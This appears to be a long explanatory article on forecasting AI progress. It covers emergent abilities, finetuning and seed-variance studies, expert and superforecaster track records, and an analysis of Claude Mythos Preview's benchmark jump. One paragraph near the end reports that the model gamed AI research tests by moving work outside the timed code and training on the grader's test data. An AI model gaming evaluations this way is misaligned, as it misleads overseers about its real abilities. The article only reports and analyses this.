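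Some tasks may also be impossible for models below a certain size. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, can't solve without a minimum number of layers. This limit doesn't depend on how answers are scored, but the problem is artificial, and few real tasks have a known minimum. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

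### Measuring rare successes

If a model succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, it will almost certainly score zero on a test with 100 questions. A tester can find its real success rate by letting it try many more times. Hu and colleagues based a metric called PassUntil on this idea, and *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wu and Lo, 2025) cites it as showing gradual improvement with model size.

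The formula above suggests how to turn rare successes into a forecast. To illustrate their argument, Schaeffer and colleagues assumed that a model's loss per token falls as a power of its number of parameters, *N*. Under that assumption, taking logarithms twice gives a straight line:

ln(−ln(success rate)) = constant + *α* ln *N*

where *α* is negative. Suppose a small model succeeds 0.01 percent of the time and one ten times larger succeeds 1 percent of the time. The value of −ln(success rate) has halved, from 9.2 to 4.6. If it halves again with each tenfold increase in size, the next two models will succeed 10 percent and 32 percent of the time. On an ordinary 100-question test, the four models would score about 0, 1, 10 and 32, and the first two scores would give little hint of the others.

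To measure the smallest model's rate, the tester might need 100,000 attempts, which would produce about ten successes. Ten can be enough for a reliable forecast because the double logarithm reduces the effect of errors in the measured rate. If the true rate were half the measured rate, the prediction for the third model would be 12 percent instead of 10.

This method works best when a computer can check each attempt, as with programs or arithmetic. It works poorly on multiple-choice tests, where lucky guesses far outnumber the rare real successes. It also assumes a straight-line trend, which may not hold. If a task requires a model of some minimum size, a smaller one may never succeed, however many times it tries.

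### Finetuning a model that can't yet do the task

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* that finetuning, which is further training on examples of a particular task, makes an ability appear in weaker models than it otherwise would. With more examples, it appears in even weaker models. A forecaster can measure this shift in today's models and work backward to predict how capable a model must be to show the ability without finetuning.

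They described a model's strength by its pretraining loss, *ℓ*, and its score on the task by

score = *A* × max(*E* − *ℓ*, 0) + *B*

The score stays at *B*, roughly the level of chance, until the loss falls to *E*. After that it rises in a straight line with slope *A*. The point *E* depends on the number of finetuning examples, *D*:

*E*(*D*) = *k*(log *D*)^*a* + *C*

The researchers finetuned the same model on different numbers of examples and fitted both equations to all the results together. They then set *D* to the small number of worked examples in an ordinary prompt and took the resulting *E* as the forecast.

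The researchers tested the method on OpenLLaMA, a family of openly available models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. They used checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, as models of different strengths. They made their forecasts from the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints, nearly all of which performed at chance without finetuning, and checked the forecasts against the larger models. On all four tests, the predicted loss was within 0.1 of the true loss.

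They also left out the stronger checkpoints to see how early the forecast would have worked:

| Test | Content | Training computation between the forecast and the ability |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Examination questions in 57 subjects | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | Mathematical word problems | 3.9 times |
| CoLA | Judging whether sentences are grammatical | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday reasoning | 1.9 times |

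If better methods and bigger computers together add the equivalent of eighteen times as much computation each year, as in the earlier example, a factor of four gives only about six months' warning and a factor of two about three. The results were also noisier than they appear in the table. On GSM8K, one forecast narrowly missed the 0.1 margin even though earlier and later forecasts succeeded. Snell and colleagues note that OpenAI had made predictions across a factor of 1,000, but only for abilities its small models already had to some degree.

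Their most ambitious forecast was for APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. Meta's Llama 2 models solved almost none of them. They predicted that the ability would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion, but they couldn't check because the largest Llama 2 had 70 billion. They also don't know why finetuning has this effect. It might speed up a change that would have happened later or bring out something the model can already do.

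### Comparing many models and splitting the questions

Finetuning requires access to a model's weights, and often to its checkpoints. A less demanding method uses published scores from many companies' models. The forecaster places the models on a common capability scale, similar to the ECI, and fits an S-shaped curve that predicts success on the new task from a model's position on that scale. Ruan and colleagues proposed a version of this method in 2024, based on correlations across model families.

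An S-shaped curve is hard to extrapolate from its bottom, where it is almost flat. If every model so far scores at chance, a curve that starts rising next year fits the data as well as one that starts rising in ten years. Wu and Lo object that forecasters usually include in their fits some models that have already passed the threshold. Such fits can predict how fast an ability will improve once it has appeared, but they don't show that anyone could have predicted its appearance.

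Wu and Lo looked for information in the flat part of the curve. They gave 56 models a continuous score on every question and sorted the questions by how well the weaker models had done on them. As models grew, their scores on hard questions fell and then rose, while their scores on easy questions rose, fell, and rose again. These opposite trends roughly canceled out until scores on the easy questions began their second rise, and at about that point the overall score began to rise sharply.

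A question about the direction in which heat does not flow shows how a larger model can do worse. On average, the smaller models gave a 29 percent chance to "hot to cold without external energy", which would be right if the question had no "not", and only 18 percent to the correct answer. A model that has learned some physics but misses the "not" will do worse than one that guesses.

Wu and Lo make a forecast by dividing the questions into three groups by difficulty, fitting one curve to the easiest group and another to the hardest, and averaging the two. They convert the result into ordinary accuracy. On MMLU, their method predicted the rise in accuracy using only results from models before the rise, while a standard S-shaped fit did not. On an arithmetic test, the standard fit did reasonably well but missed the acceleration.

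This result is promising, but it is easier to get in hindsight. The researchers identified the threshold by looking at where accuracy had taken off, whereas someone forecasting in advance wouldn't know that a threshold was near. They also chose the shapes of their curves to match the patterns they had observed. On MMLU, the curve for easy questions came out too high and the curve for hard questions too low, so the forecast succeeded partly because these errors canceled out. The method also requires multiple-choice questions or another task that gives each answer a continuous score.

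### Training runs that differ only by chance

There may be no single size or loss at which an ability appears, though all these methods look for one. A number called the random seed sets a model's starting values and can also set the order of its training data. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained the same small models repeatedly with different seeds. In one experiment, they trained models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 seeds at each model size.

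At many sizes, some models could do the longer sums and others mostly couldn't, with few in between. These two clusters remained when the researchers used a continuous measure of error, so the scoring rule hadn't created them. As the models got bigger, the most common result jumped from failure to success, but the share of runs that succeeded rose more gradually. The change at three layers was abrupt, since no run with fewer layers learned the skill and some with three did. That minimum was well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

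Training large models hundreds of times would cost far too much, so for a more realistic test the researchers took two of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and replaced part of each with random values. They then trained 80 copies of each on news text mixed with exam questions. When exam questions made up 10 percent of the mix, the smaller model's copies split into a group scoring near 0 percent and a group scoring 25 percent or above. The larger model's copies all scored around 25 percent or better. Since guessing earns 25 percent, the split was mostly between copies that had learned to answer in the right format, a much simpler skill than mathematics or programming, and copies that hadn't.

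Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found similar randomness in models trained from scratch. They studied Pythia, a family of small open models trained from ten random seeds at each size. At 160 and 410 million parameters, all ten runs learned to continue a repeated sequence. At smaller sizes, some runs never learned to, and the others learned at very different points in training.

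They also found what had changed inside the models. A transformer contains attention heads, which determine how much each earlier token affects the next prediction. Some heads had just learned to focus on the relevant tokens when the ability appeared. When the researchers copied these attention patterns into the checkpoint from just before the change, that checkpoint gained most of the missing ability. The jump therefore reflected a real change in how these models worked, although its timing depended partly on chance.

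A forecaster who expects two clusters should give the probability of success along with the likely score in each case. Suppose a model of today's size has a 30 percent chance of learning some skill, and the next size up has an 80 percent chance. Models that learn it score 70 percent on a test and the others score 5. The average score rises from 24.5 to 57, but no model will score anywhere near 24.5. It is the problem Carla had with her midpoint, in a more extreme form. If a laboratory trains one model of each size, it could see any of four histories:

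| Today's size | Next size | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | Succeeds | 56% |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | 24% |
| Fails | Fails | 14% |
| Succeeds | Fails | 6% |

The underlying chances are identical in all three histories, but people will say in the first that the ability emerged at the larger size, in the second that it was there all along, and in the third that bigger models don't help.

The forecast also depends on how many laboratories are trying. If five laboratories each train a model of today's size, and each model has an independent 30 percent chance of having the skill, there is an 83 percent chance that at least one will have it. Someone who had seen a single failed run and gave the next one only a 2 percent chance would record 5.6 bits of surprise if it succeeded, compared with 1.7 bits for someone who knew the true chance was 30 percent.

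Nobody has trained a leading model hundreds of times to find out whether chance matters as much for such models. In both studies, larger models learned the skill more reliably, which suggests that chance matters less for abilities well within a model's reach. It could still matter a lot for the newest abilities, which people most want to forecast.

### Abilities gained without a bigger model

Model size was already an unreliable guide when Wei and colleagues drew up their list. GPT-3 needed 175 billion parameters to add four- or five-digit numbers from a prompt. But Wei and colleagues report that other researchers finetuned LaMDA to write out its intermediate steps, and this began to help with eight-digit addition at only 40 million parameters. Better training data can also reduce the size a model needs. Du and colleagues note that a 13-billion-parameter model from Meta outperformed the largest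 GPT-3 on MMLU.

Reinforcement learning and tools widen this gap, because they can change what a model does while its size stays the same. An agent that has to get 30 steps right in a row, and succeeds at each with probability 0.95, finishes 21 percent of its tasks, as in the earlier table. Suppose it can run a test after each step and try once more if the test finds a mistake. It will then finish 45 percent of its tasks if the test catches half of its mistakes, and 93 percent if the test catches all of them. The underlying model is no better at any single step, so a forecast based on its size or pretraining loss would miss the whole improvement.

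In this example, a forecaster would do better to measure how often the agent makes a mistake, how often it notices, and how often it can recover. Each of these rates may improve gradually and be measurable while the agent still fails most long tasks. But a new tool can change one of them suddenly, in which case the forecaster needs to know when the tool will be ready.

Finetuning may be less useful for predicting the abilities of such agents than it was for examination questions. Snell and colleagues warn that an agent may have to combine many different skills, and that finetuning on one narrow task may not reveal when it will be able to combine them.

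## How well expert panels and superforecasters foresaw recent progress

Researchers usually test a method of prediction on jumps that have already happened, so they know roughly where to look. Forecasts recorded in advance give a better idea of how much anyone foresaw. Three large projects have collected such forecasts about AI from researchers, members of the public and superforecasters, people selected for their unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments. Most of these forecasters expected AI's abilities to improve more slowly than they did, but they were better at predicting how little the economy would change.

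### Three ways of collecting forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on subjects such as AI, climate change and pandemics. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, participants discussed their forecasts in four stages and were rewarded for accuracy and for written reasons that helped others improve their forecasts. They answered 172 questions, 38 of which had known outcomes by mid-2025. For one question, they forecast the year in which an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students.

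The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has surveyed the same people roughly every month since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three rounds, with 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The experts were computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people working in the AI industry. The institute pays them about $167 per survey and also awards prizes for accuracy and for well-argued reasons.

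Many LEAP questions ask for a number. For FrontierMath, a benchmark of problems that might take a mathematics PhD student several days, panelists predict the highest score any AI model will reach by certain dates. Each panelist gives a 25th, a 50th and a 75th percentile. The 75th percentile is a score that the panelist thinks has a 75 percent chance of being too high. A standard way to score such answers is the quantile loss:

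loss = *τ*(*y* − *q*) if *y* is above *q*, and (1 − *τ*)(*q* − *y*) if it is below

Here *q* is the forecast, *y* is the outcome, and *τ* is 0.75 for a 75th percentile. If a panelist's 75th percentile is 60, the loss is 15 when the score is 80 and 5 when it is 40. With these unequal penalties, panelists do best on average by giving their honest 75th percentile.

Of the people who agreed to join LEAP, 28 percent had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI risk, compared with 14 percent of those the institute invited. Only 8 percent worked at top AI companies, compared with 18 percent of those invited. Murphy and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for these differences, which barely changed the results. But weighting can't recover what the company employees who didn't join may have known.

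AI Impacts surveys many more researchers, but less often. In December 2024 it wrote to 19,874 people who had published at six leading AI venues the year before. Of these, 2,052 (10 percent) replied, and AI Impacts analyzed 1,580 of the replies, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian business site Portfolio. AI Impacts published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. This survey, too, probably underrepresents employees of the leading companies, because those companies now publish less at such venues.

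Far fewer than 1,580 people answered most of the questions. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the group shows most questions to a random 5 to 50 percent of respondents so that it can ask more questions. It also tests different wordings by giving some people a year and asking for a probability, and giving others a probability and asking for a year. AI Impacts pays researchers for taking part and advises readers to treat the answers as rough estimates.

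Forecasts can depend heavily on how a question is worded. The researchers' median date was 2042 for an even chance of machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 for an even chance that every occupation could be automated. AI Impacts couldn't fully explain the 56-year gap.

Researchers in the same survey gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a long-standing problem in mathematics, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute selected in 2000. This is hard to reconcile with the forecast that machines would outdo people at every task by 2042, unless the researchers thought people couldn't solve such problems either.

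### Forecasts and outcomes

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and is a LEAP panelist, compared many of these forecasts with what happened. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, experts had been somewhat closer, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. The table combines his figures with the institute's own and with those from an AI Digest survey in which 421 people predicted where AI would be at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports how accurate they were.

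| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% chance (superforecasters) and 8.6% (experts), made in 2022 | Gold-level score in July 2025 |
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% (AI Digest survey) | 40.7% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2030 | 75% (LEAP experts) and 50% (LEAP public) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), end of 2026 | 14% (LEAP experts) | At least 33% soon after the survey closed |
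| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (LEAP experts), 3.5 (superforecasters) and 3 (public) | 3 hours 6 minutes by May 2026 |
| US work hours assisted by generative AI, end of 2025 | 4% (LEAP) | 5.7% |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion a year (AI Digest survey) | $30.4 billion |
| Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion a year (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
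| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | 2054 (AI researchers) | September 2026 |

The mathematical result was a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Forecasters' predicted dates were years or decades too late for several of these questions, but some of the gaps are smaller than they first appear.

LiveCodeBench Pro tests difficult programming. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that LEAP experts expected AI to score 14 percent on the benchmark's hardest problems by the end of 2026 and 33 percent by 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent soon after the survey closed. Todd gives 53 percent as the best score at the end of 2025.

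A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so 33 percent meant five right answers. Four earlier models had solved one problem each, for a total of three different problems. GPT-5.2 therefore solved only two that no model had solved before. Even so, the forecasts were very probably too low, because a model with a true success rate of 14 percent would get five or more right only about 5 percent of the time. But 15 problems are too few to show how far off the forecasts were.

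Todd says most forecasters expected AI to reach a time horizon of three hours by the end of 2026, and that it did so in April. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives figures slightly more favorable to the panel. The survey opened on April 20, 2026, when the record was 1.5 hours. On May 8, three days before it closed, METR published a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That exceeded the public's median forecast but not the experts' or superforecasters', though it covered most of the progress those two groups had expected in more than eight months.

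LEAP's panelists underestimated the share of US work hours that generative AI would assist at the end of 2025, but they may have overestimated its growth. LEAP told them the share was about 2 percent in late 2024, so their forecast of 4 percent implied a doubling. The economists who made that estimate later revised it, and Murphy and colleagues now use 4.1 percent, the middle of a range from 1.6 to 6.6. If 4.1 percent is the right starting point and the later measurement is comparable, the share grew by about 40 percent.

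A bad starting figure also explains part of the error in the AI Digest survey's revenue forecast. The survey gave a combined annualized revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) of $4.7 billion for the three companies, using an OpenAI figure that was several months old. Epoch AI estimates that the correct figure for the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple in a year, which would have taken it from $6.4 billion to at most $19.2 billion, but it grew nearly fivefold.

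### How surprising was the Olympiad result?

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that the 2022 participants assigned to four AI results: the Olympiad result and scores on MATH (competition problems), MMLU (the examination questions described earlier) and QuALITY (a reading test with long passages). The formula −log₂(*p*) converts each probability *p* into bits of surprise.

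| Result | Superforecasters' probability | Bits | Experts' probability | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 5.4 | 8.6% | 3.5 |
| MATH | 9.3% | 3.4 | 21.4% | 2.2 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 3.8 | 25% | 2.0 |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 2.3 | 43.5% | 1.2 |

An outcome with a true chance of 2.3 percent happens about once in 43 tries, so bad luck could explain the superforecasters' miss on the Olympiad alone. Luck is a less likely explanation for all four results together. Across the four, the bits add up to 15 for superforecasters and 9 for experts, which means the experts gave this combination of results about 65 times as much probability as the superforecasters did.

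But adding bits assumes the results are independent, and these plainly weren't. Language models improved faster than expected, which raised scores in both mathematics and reading. Someone who misjudged that one trend would have missed all four. The table is therefore strong evidence that both groups underestimated how quickly language models would improve, but much weaker evidence that superforecasters misjudge new technologies in general.

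Their record on other subjects supports this caution. Across all 38 resolved questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts were also both too optimistic about climate technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was about 0.01 million.

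The participants did much better than a comparison group of educated members of the public. But individually they failed to beat two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate by about one standard deviation, but even that didn't clearly beat extending the trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or rare events that didn't occur. Still, the result gives little reason to prefer one expert's intuition to a good trend line.

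### Why forecasters expected slower progress

In early 2025, Todd couldn't tell whether the faster progress that had begun in 2024 would continue or fall back to the old rate, so he often assumed something halfway between, as Carla did in the earlier example. The faster trend continued, and he attributes much of his error to this assumption, which was reasonable at the time. He also gave too little weight to the possibility of further acceleration.

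His other mistake was thinking in percentage points when benchmark scores were low, which understates progress. In August 2025 he predicted a FrontierMath score of 32 percent for the end of 2026, which was higher than most forecasts but still far too low.

Extrapolations of the record score depend heavily on the scale used. The record was 2 percent when the AI Digest survey opened in late 2024 and 40.7 percent at the end of 2025. If it had kept rising by the same number of percentage points each month, it would have been about 70 percent in September 2026. If its log-odds had kept rising at the same rate, it would have been about 90 percent. The actual score was 94 percent. Two scores are weak evidence of a trend, and the second was not available in August 2025, but extrapolating the log-odds in January 2026 would have come close.

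Todd says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts then improved. He had also expected too large a gap in mathematics between solving hard problems with known answers, as in FrontierMath, and finding something new. He gave AI a 7 percent chance of solving a Millennium problem by December 2027, so the solution was a 3.8-bit surprise to him.

LEAP experts were less pessimistic than the researchers who had answered 2054. The median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium problem by 2040. The two forecasts aren't directly comparable, because substantial help is easier than a solution by AI alone. The LEAP experts also disagreed widely, with a quarter giving more than 81 percent and a quarter less than 30. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people who did foresee such progress,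 in July 2025.

Even forecasters known for expecting very fast progress sometimes underestimated it. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI rapidly takes over AI research. Todd reports that events overall have moved at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace, but that revenue has grown faster than it predicted. The scenario projected revenue of $38 billion a year for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) used METR's figures for Anthropic to estimate that AI was already speeding up research as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later, a result it called very unexpected.

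### Forecasts that were accurate or too high

Besides FrontierMath, AI Digest's respondents came close on RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning tasks, forecasting a score of 1.1 when the actual result was 1.13. They overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software problems (88 percent forecast, 80.9 percent actual). They underestimated progress on using a computer by sight (60 percent forecast, 72.6 percent actual) and on cybersecurity (62 percent forecast, 82 percent actual).

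These respondents were not typical. AI Digest recruited them mainly through X and its own newsletter, and half expected machines that could outperform people at every task by 2030. Those who expected such machines later predicted benchmark scores about as accurately as those who expected them sooner. A person can expect scores to rise quickly while doubting that high scores are good evidence of general ability.

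Forecasting platforms add a little evidence, though some of their questions drew few people. On Metaculus, where forecasters stake no money, an early snapshot of *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024) showed a median of 65.7 percent from 15 forecasters, which was 25 points too high. A later estimate from 22 forecasters was 42.4 percent and nearly correct, but by then they had much less of the year left to predict.

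A larger group of 118 forecasters answered Metaculus' *How many problems solved by AI will the official FrontierMath Open Problems*, a question about previously unsolved problems. They gave about a 37 percent chance that AI would have solved two or more by the start of May 2026, and it had solved one or fewer. The group expected little from AI in open-ended mathematics and was right in May, four months before the Navier–Stokes solution.

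Company leaders have more often predicted dates that were too early than too late. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts three such predictions as missed: Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Sam Altman's that agents would join the workforce that year, and Dario Amodei's that AI would be writing 90 percent of code. Its list has only five settled predictions, chosen partly for being loud, so its 20 percent success rate is weak evidence about leaders' forecasts in general. Todd's rule of thumb is that what leaders promised in six months arrived in six to 18 months. A prediction can therefore miss its deadline and still give a better idea of the pace than a panel's forecast of the same thing a decade later.

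### Early results can only show that forecasts were too low

By October 2026, a forecast for 2030 could already have proved too low, but not too high. This distorts any early review of long-range forecasts. Suppose a panel gives each of 100 unrelated achievements a 10 percent chance of happening by the end of 2026 and a 50 percent chance by 2030. If these chances are exactly right, about ten achievements will happen by the end of 2026. A reviewer at that point would find about ten that came before their median dates and none that came after.

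Several of the most striking rows in the table have this problem, including FrontierMath for 2030 and the mathematics forecast for 2054. Forecasts for the end of 2025 are a fairer test because they could by now have proved either too high or too low. Revenue, work hours, computer use and cybersecurity were higher than forecast. SWE-bench Verified and public concern about technology were lower, and FrontierMath was almost exactly as forecast. Taken alone, these results would suggest only a modest tendency to underestimate.

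The bias is also unlikely to explain misses as large as some of those in 2026. LEAP experts had expected models to take five years to reach a FrontierMath score that they passed in little more than one. But the choice of questions helped make such errors possible. A benchmark is worth forecasting only while models still do badly on it, so organizers tend to pick tests on which scores can still rise a lot. Many of these tests cover mathematics and programming, so several missed forecasts may reflect a single unexpected improvement in reasoning.

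### The dispute over LEAP's scenarios for 2030

LEAP also asked about AI progress as a whole. Panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030, then predicted what percentage of the panel would eventually choose each as the best match for reality. The experts' average answers were 28 percent for slow and 23 percent for rapid. Murphy and colleagues initially reported these figures as the probability of each scenario.

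Critics objected that a share of votes is different from a probability. Suppose Dana is certain that 23 percent of the panel will choose "rapid", while Emil thinks there's a 23 percent chance that everyone will choose it and a 77 percent chance that nobody will. Both can reasonably answer 23, even though only Emil thinks most of the panel might choose "rapid". One of the report's authors defended the original description, but the institute changed it to say what share of panelists the average expert expected to choose each scenario.

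Another complaint was that even the "slow" scenario assumed a lot of progress. In it, AI can handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots can make coffee. Panelists had no option for less progress. The author replied that panelists were choosing the closest description, so even slower progress would count as slow, and that some of them thought AI had already reached that level. If panelists disagree that much about the present, their answers about 2030 are hard to interpret. The benchmark forecasts avoid this problem because their outcomes are numbers.

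Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, has made a related complaint about a later LEAP survey. In its summary, the institute called superforecasters the most bullish group because their median forecast had AI beating a human forecasting benchmark by 2028. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* points out that many of them thought such a win would mean little, which their median date doesn't show. Some noted that if enough AI systems kept trying, one would eventually win by chance. Good Judgment has an obvious interest in defending human forecasters, but it took these comments from the institute's own full report.

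### Better forecasts of economic effects

Most forecasters expected AI to have little effect on total output and employment by 2026, and Todd agrees they were right. He predicted in early 2025 that most of the economy would carry on much as normal for a while, though his forecasts of AI's abilities proved too low. Forecasters can underestimate AI's abilities and still predict its economic effects correctly, because companies need time to put a new ability to use.

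AI Digest's respondents had nearly the opposite pattern of errors. They predicted several benchmarks well, but expected 2 percent of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, and only about 0.6 percent did. They also underestimated revenue by almost half, so they didn't overestimate all of AI's effects. AI companies' revenue can rise very fast without changing much in an economy as large as that of the United States.

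A 2026 survey led by Ezra Karger, who also works on LEAP, separated forecasts of AI's economic effects from forecasts of AI progress by asking what would happen to the economy if progress were slow, moderate or rapid. Klement on Investing's *How fast is AI going to develop?* reports that the survey's 560 participants included 69 economists, 52 AI specialists and 38 superforecasters. With moderate progress, participants expected AI to add only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points to yearly economic growth. With rapid progress, they expected much more, though only the AI specialists put growth above 4 percent a year. *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI* (Chivers, 2026) emphasized the rapid scenario, in which growth could reach levels not seen since the Second World War and a smaller share of people would work.

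Forecasters' success so far in predicting AI's effect on the economy is a weak test of longer-term predictions. Someone who thinks AI will transform the economy in the 2030s and someone who thinks it never will could both have predicted little change by 2026.

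## Checking whether an apparent jump is real

A surprising score can come from a model that has existed for months, or from the choice of trend line. Forecasters whose past predictions were too low may overlook these explanations and accept the next reported jump without checking it. Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026, is a useful example because Anthropic published its own measurements, outsiders disputed them, and enough later models have appeared to show whether the gain held up over the following six months. The model, which Anthropic did not release to the general public, attracted the most attention for its skill at attacking computer systems.

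### New, or newly visible?

The April 7 announcement of Mythos Preview was partly the disclosure of a model that Anthropic's staff were already using. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* charts internal access and release as separate events.

A delay like this doesn't create a false jump if every model has the same one, because the whole trend line shifts later by a few months and the new model is as far above it as before. A change in the delay can create a false jump. If a company used to hold its models for three months before announcing them but announces the latest after one, the new model will seem two months further ahead of the trend than it is.

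Outsiders can only estimate how far internal models are ahead of public ones. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, in early November 2026 Anthropic had three internal models better than anything the public had seen. The Indian Express reports that one finished training in July, another in August or September, and the third in September or October, so the oldest had gone unreleased for at least three months.

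An unreleased model's lead over public models, measured in months of progress, may be shorter than the wait for its release. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redrew METR's chart of Anthropic's models and found two unreleased versions plotted on the same dates as public ones. They scored only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher, or about three weeks of progress at the current rate. The newest internal model was further ahead. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR put the best public models in the spring at a time horizon of about 12 hours and internal ones at 16 or more. If horizons double every 131 days, going from 12 hours to 16 takes about eight weeks. None of these figures suggests that labs are hiding models years ahead of their products, but a lead of a few weeks or months matters when the whole jump is only a few months long.

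### How far above the trend?

Anthropic measures progress with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to the system card for Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks released with its announcement, this version combines results for about 300 models on hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. The scores therefore can't be compared directly with Epoch's.

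The system card for the next model, Claude Opus 4.7, gives the size of the jump. Anthropic fitted a straight line to its eight record-setting models up to Opus 4.6, and the line rose by 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above it:

5.8 ÷ 13.6 = 0.43 years, or about five months

Five months is far less than the ten-year cut-off AI Impacts used for historical technologies, but it is still a large departure for a model released only two months after the previous record-holder.

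Larger figures also circulated. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates from Anthropic's chart that Opus 4.6 scored roughly 153 and Mythos Preview 161. At 13.6 points a year, that eight-point gain is about seven months of progress. Two months had passed, which leaves a lead of about five months. So "seven months of progress in two" and "five months ahead of trend" can describe the same result.

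The figure of more than eight months comes from a different calculation. Anthropic divided the slope after a breakpoint by the slope before it. It tried three breakpoints, and Forecasting AI Futures gives the slopes for two of them:

| Breakpoint | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

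A single jump can produce a range like this even if the underlying rate never changes. For example, a trend might rise 13.6 points a year and also have a one-time gain of 5.8 points. Progress then seems to become 3.6 times as fast if the breakpoint is two months before the gain, but 2.2 times as fast if it is four and a half months before. These ratios therefore don't show whether the next models will also arrive faster, and Anthropic said it didn't know.

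The score was also uncertain because most of the benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, so few could help determine its position on the index. Anthropic considered the choice of benchmarks its greatest source of uncertainty. It removed groups of benchmarks and models to see whether the result still held. It also refitted the index as it would have looked at each earlier release, to check whether every new model had looked like a break in the trend at the time. Both are good checks, but outsiders can't repeat them without the internal scores.

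Cheating can also inflate a model's raw score and make the model look more skilled than it is. In a separate set of AI research tests, Mythos Preview used two tricks that Anthropic hadn't seen there before. It moved work outside the part of a program that was being timed, and it trained a forecasting model on the data the grader used for testing. Anthropic left those attempts out of the final scores.

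### Do other measures agree?

METR estimated that an early version of Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. That interval is too wide to show whether there was a jump. If we start from 12 hours for Opus 4.6 and use the 131-day doubling time, two months of ordinary progress gives nearly 17 hours, and adding a five-month lead gives about 38. Both figures are well inside the interval.

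On the day of the announcement, Donahue (2026), in *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, predicted a time horizon of 16 hours from how other models' general scores relate to their time horizons. METR reported "at least" 16 hours because it was running out of tasks that were hard enough, so the match is less impressive than it looks. Forecasting AI Futures got 87 hours by assuming more than eight months of progress and a doubling every three months. METR's interval is evidence against that high an estimate, but not against a smaller jump.

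Some analysts thought Mythos Preview was exactly on trend on Epoch's public index, a view Todd mentioned in the spring, before Epoch had published an official score for the model. One of his readers objected that the two readings weren't independent, because both started from Anthropic's data. Naam had used a Claude model to convert Anthropic's scores to Epoch's scale, which made the jump look less impressive. Forecasting AI Futures noticed that the score for an older model, Claude 3 Opus, didn't match the public one, so the conversion may contain errors.

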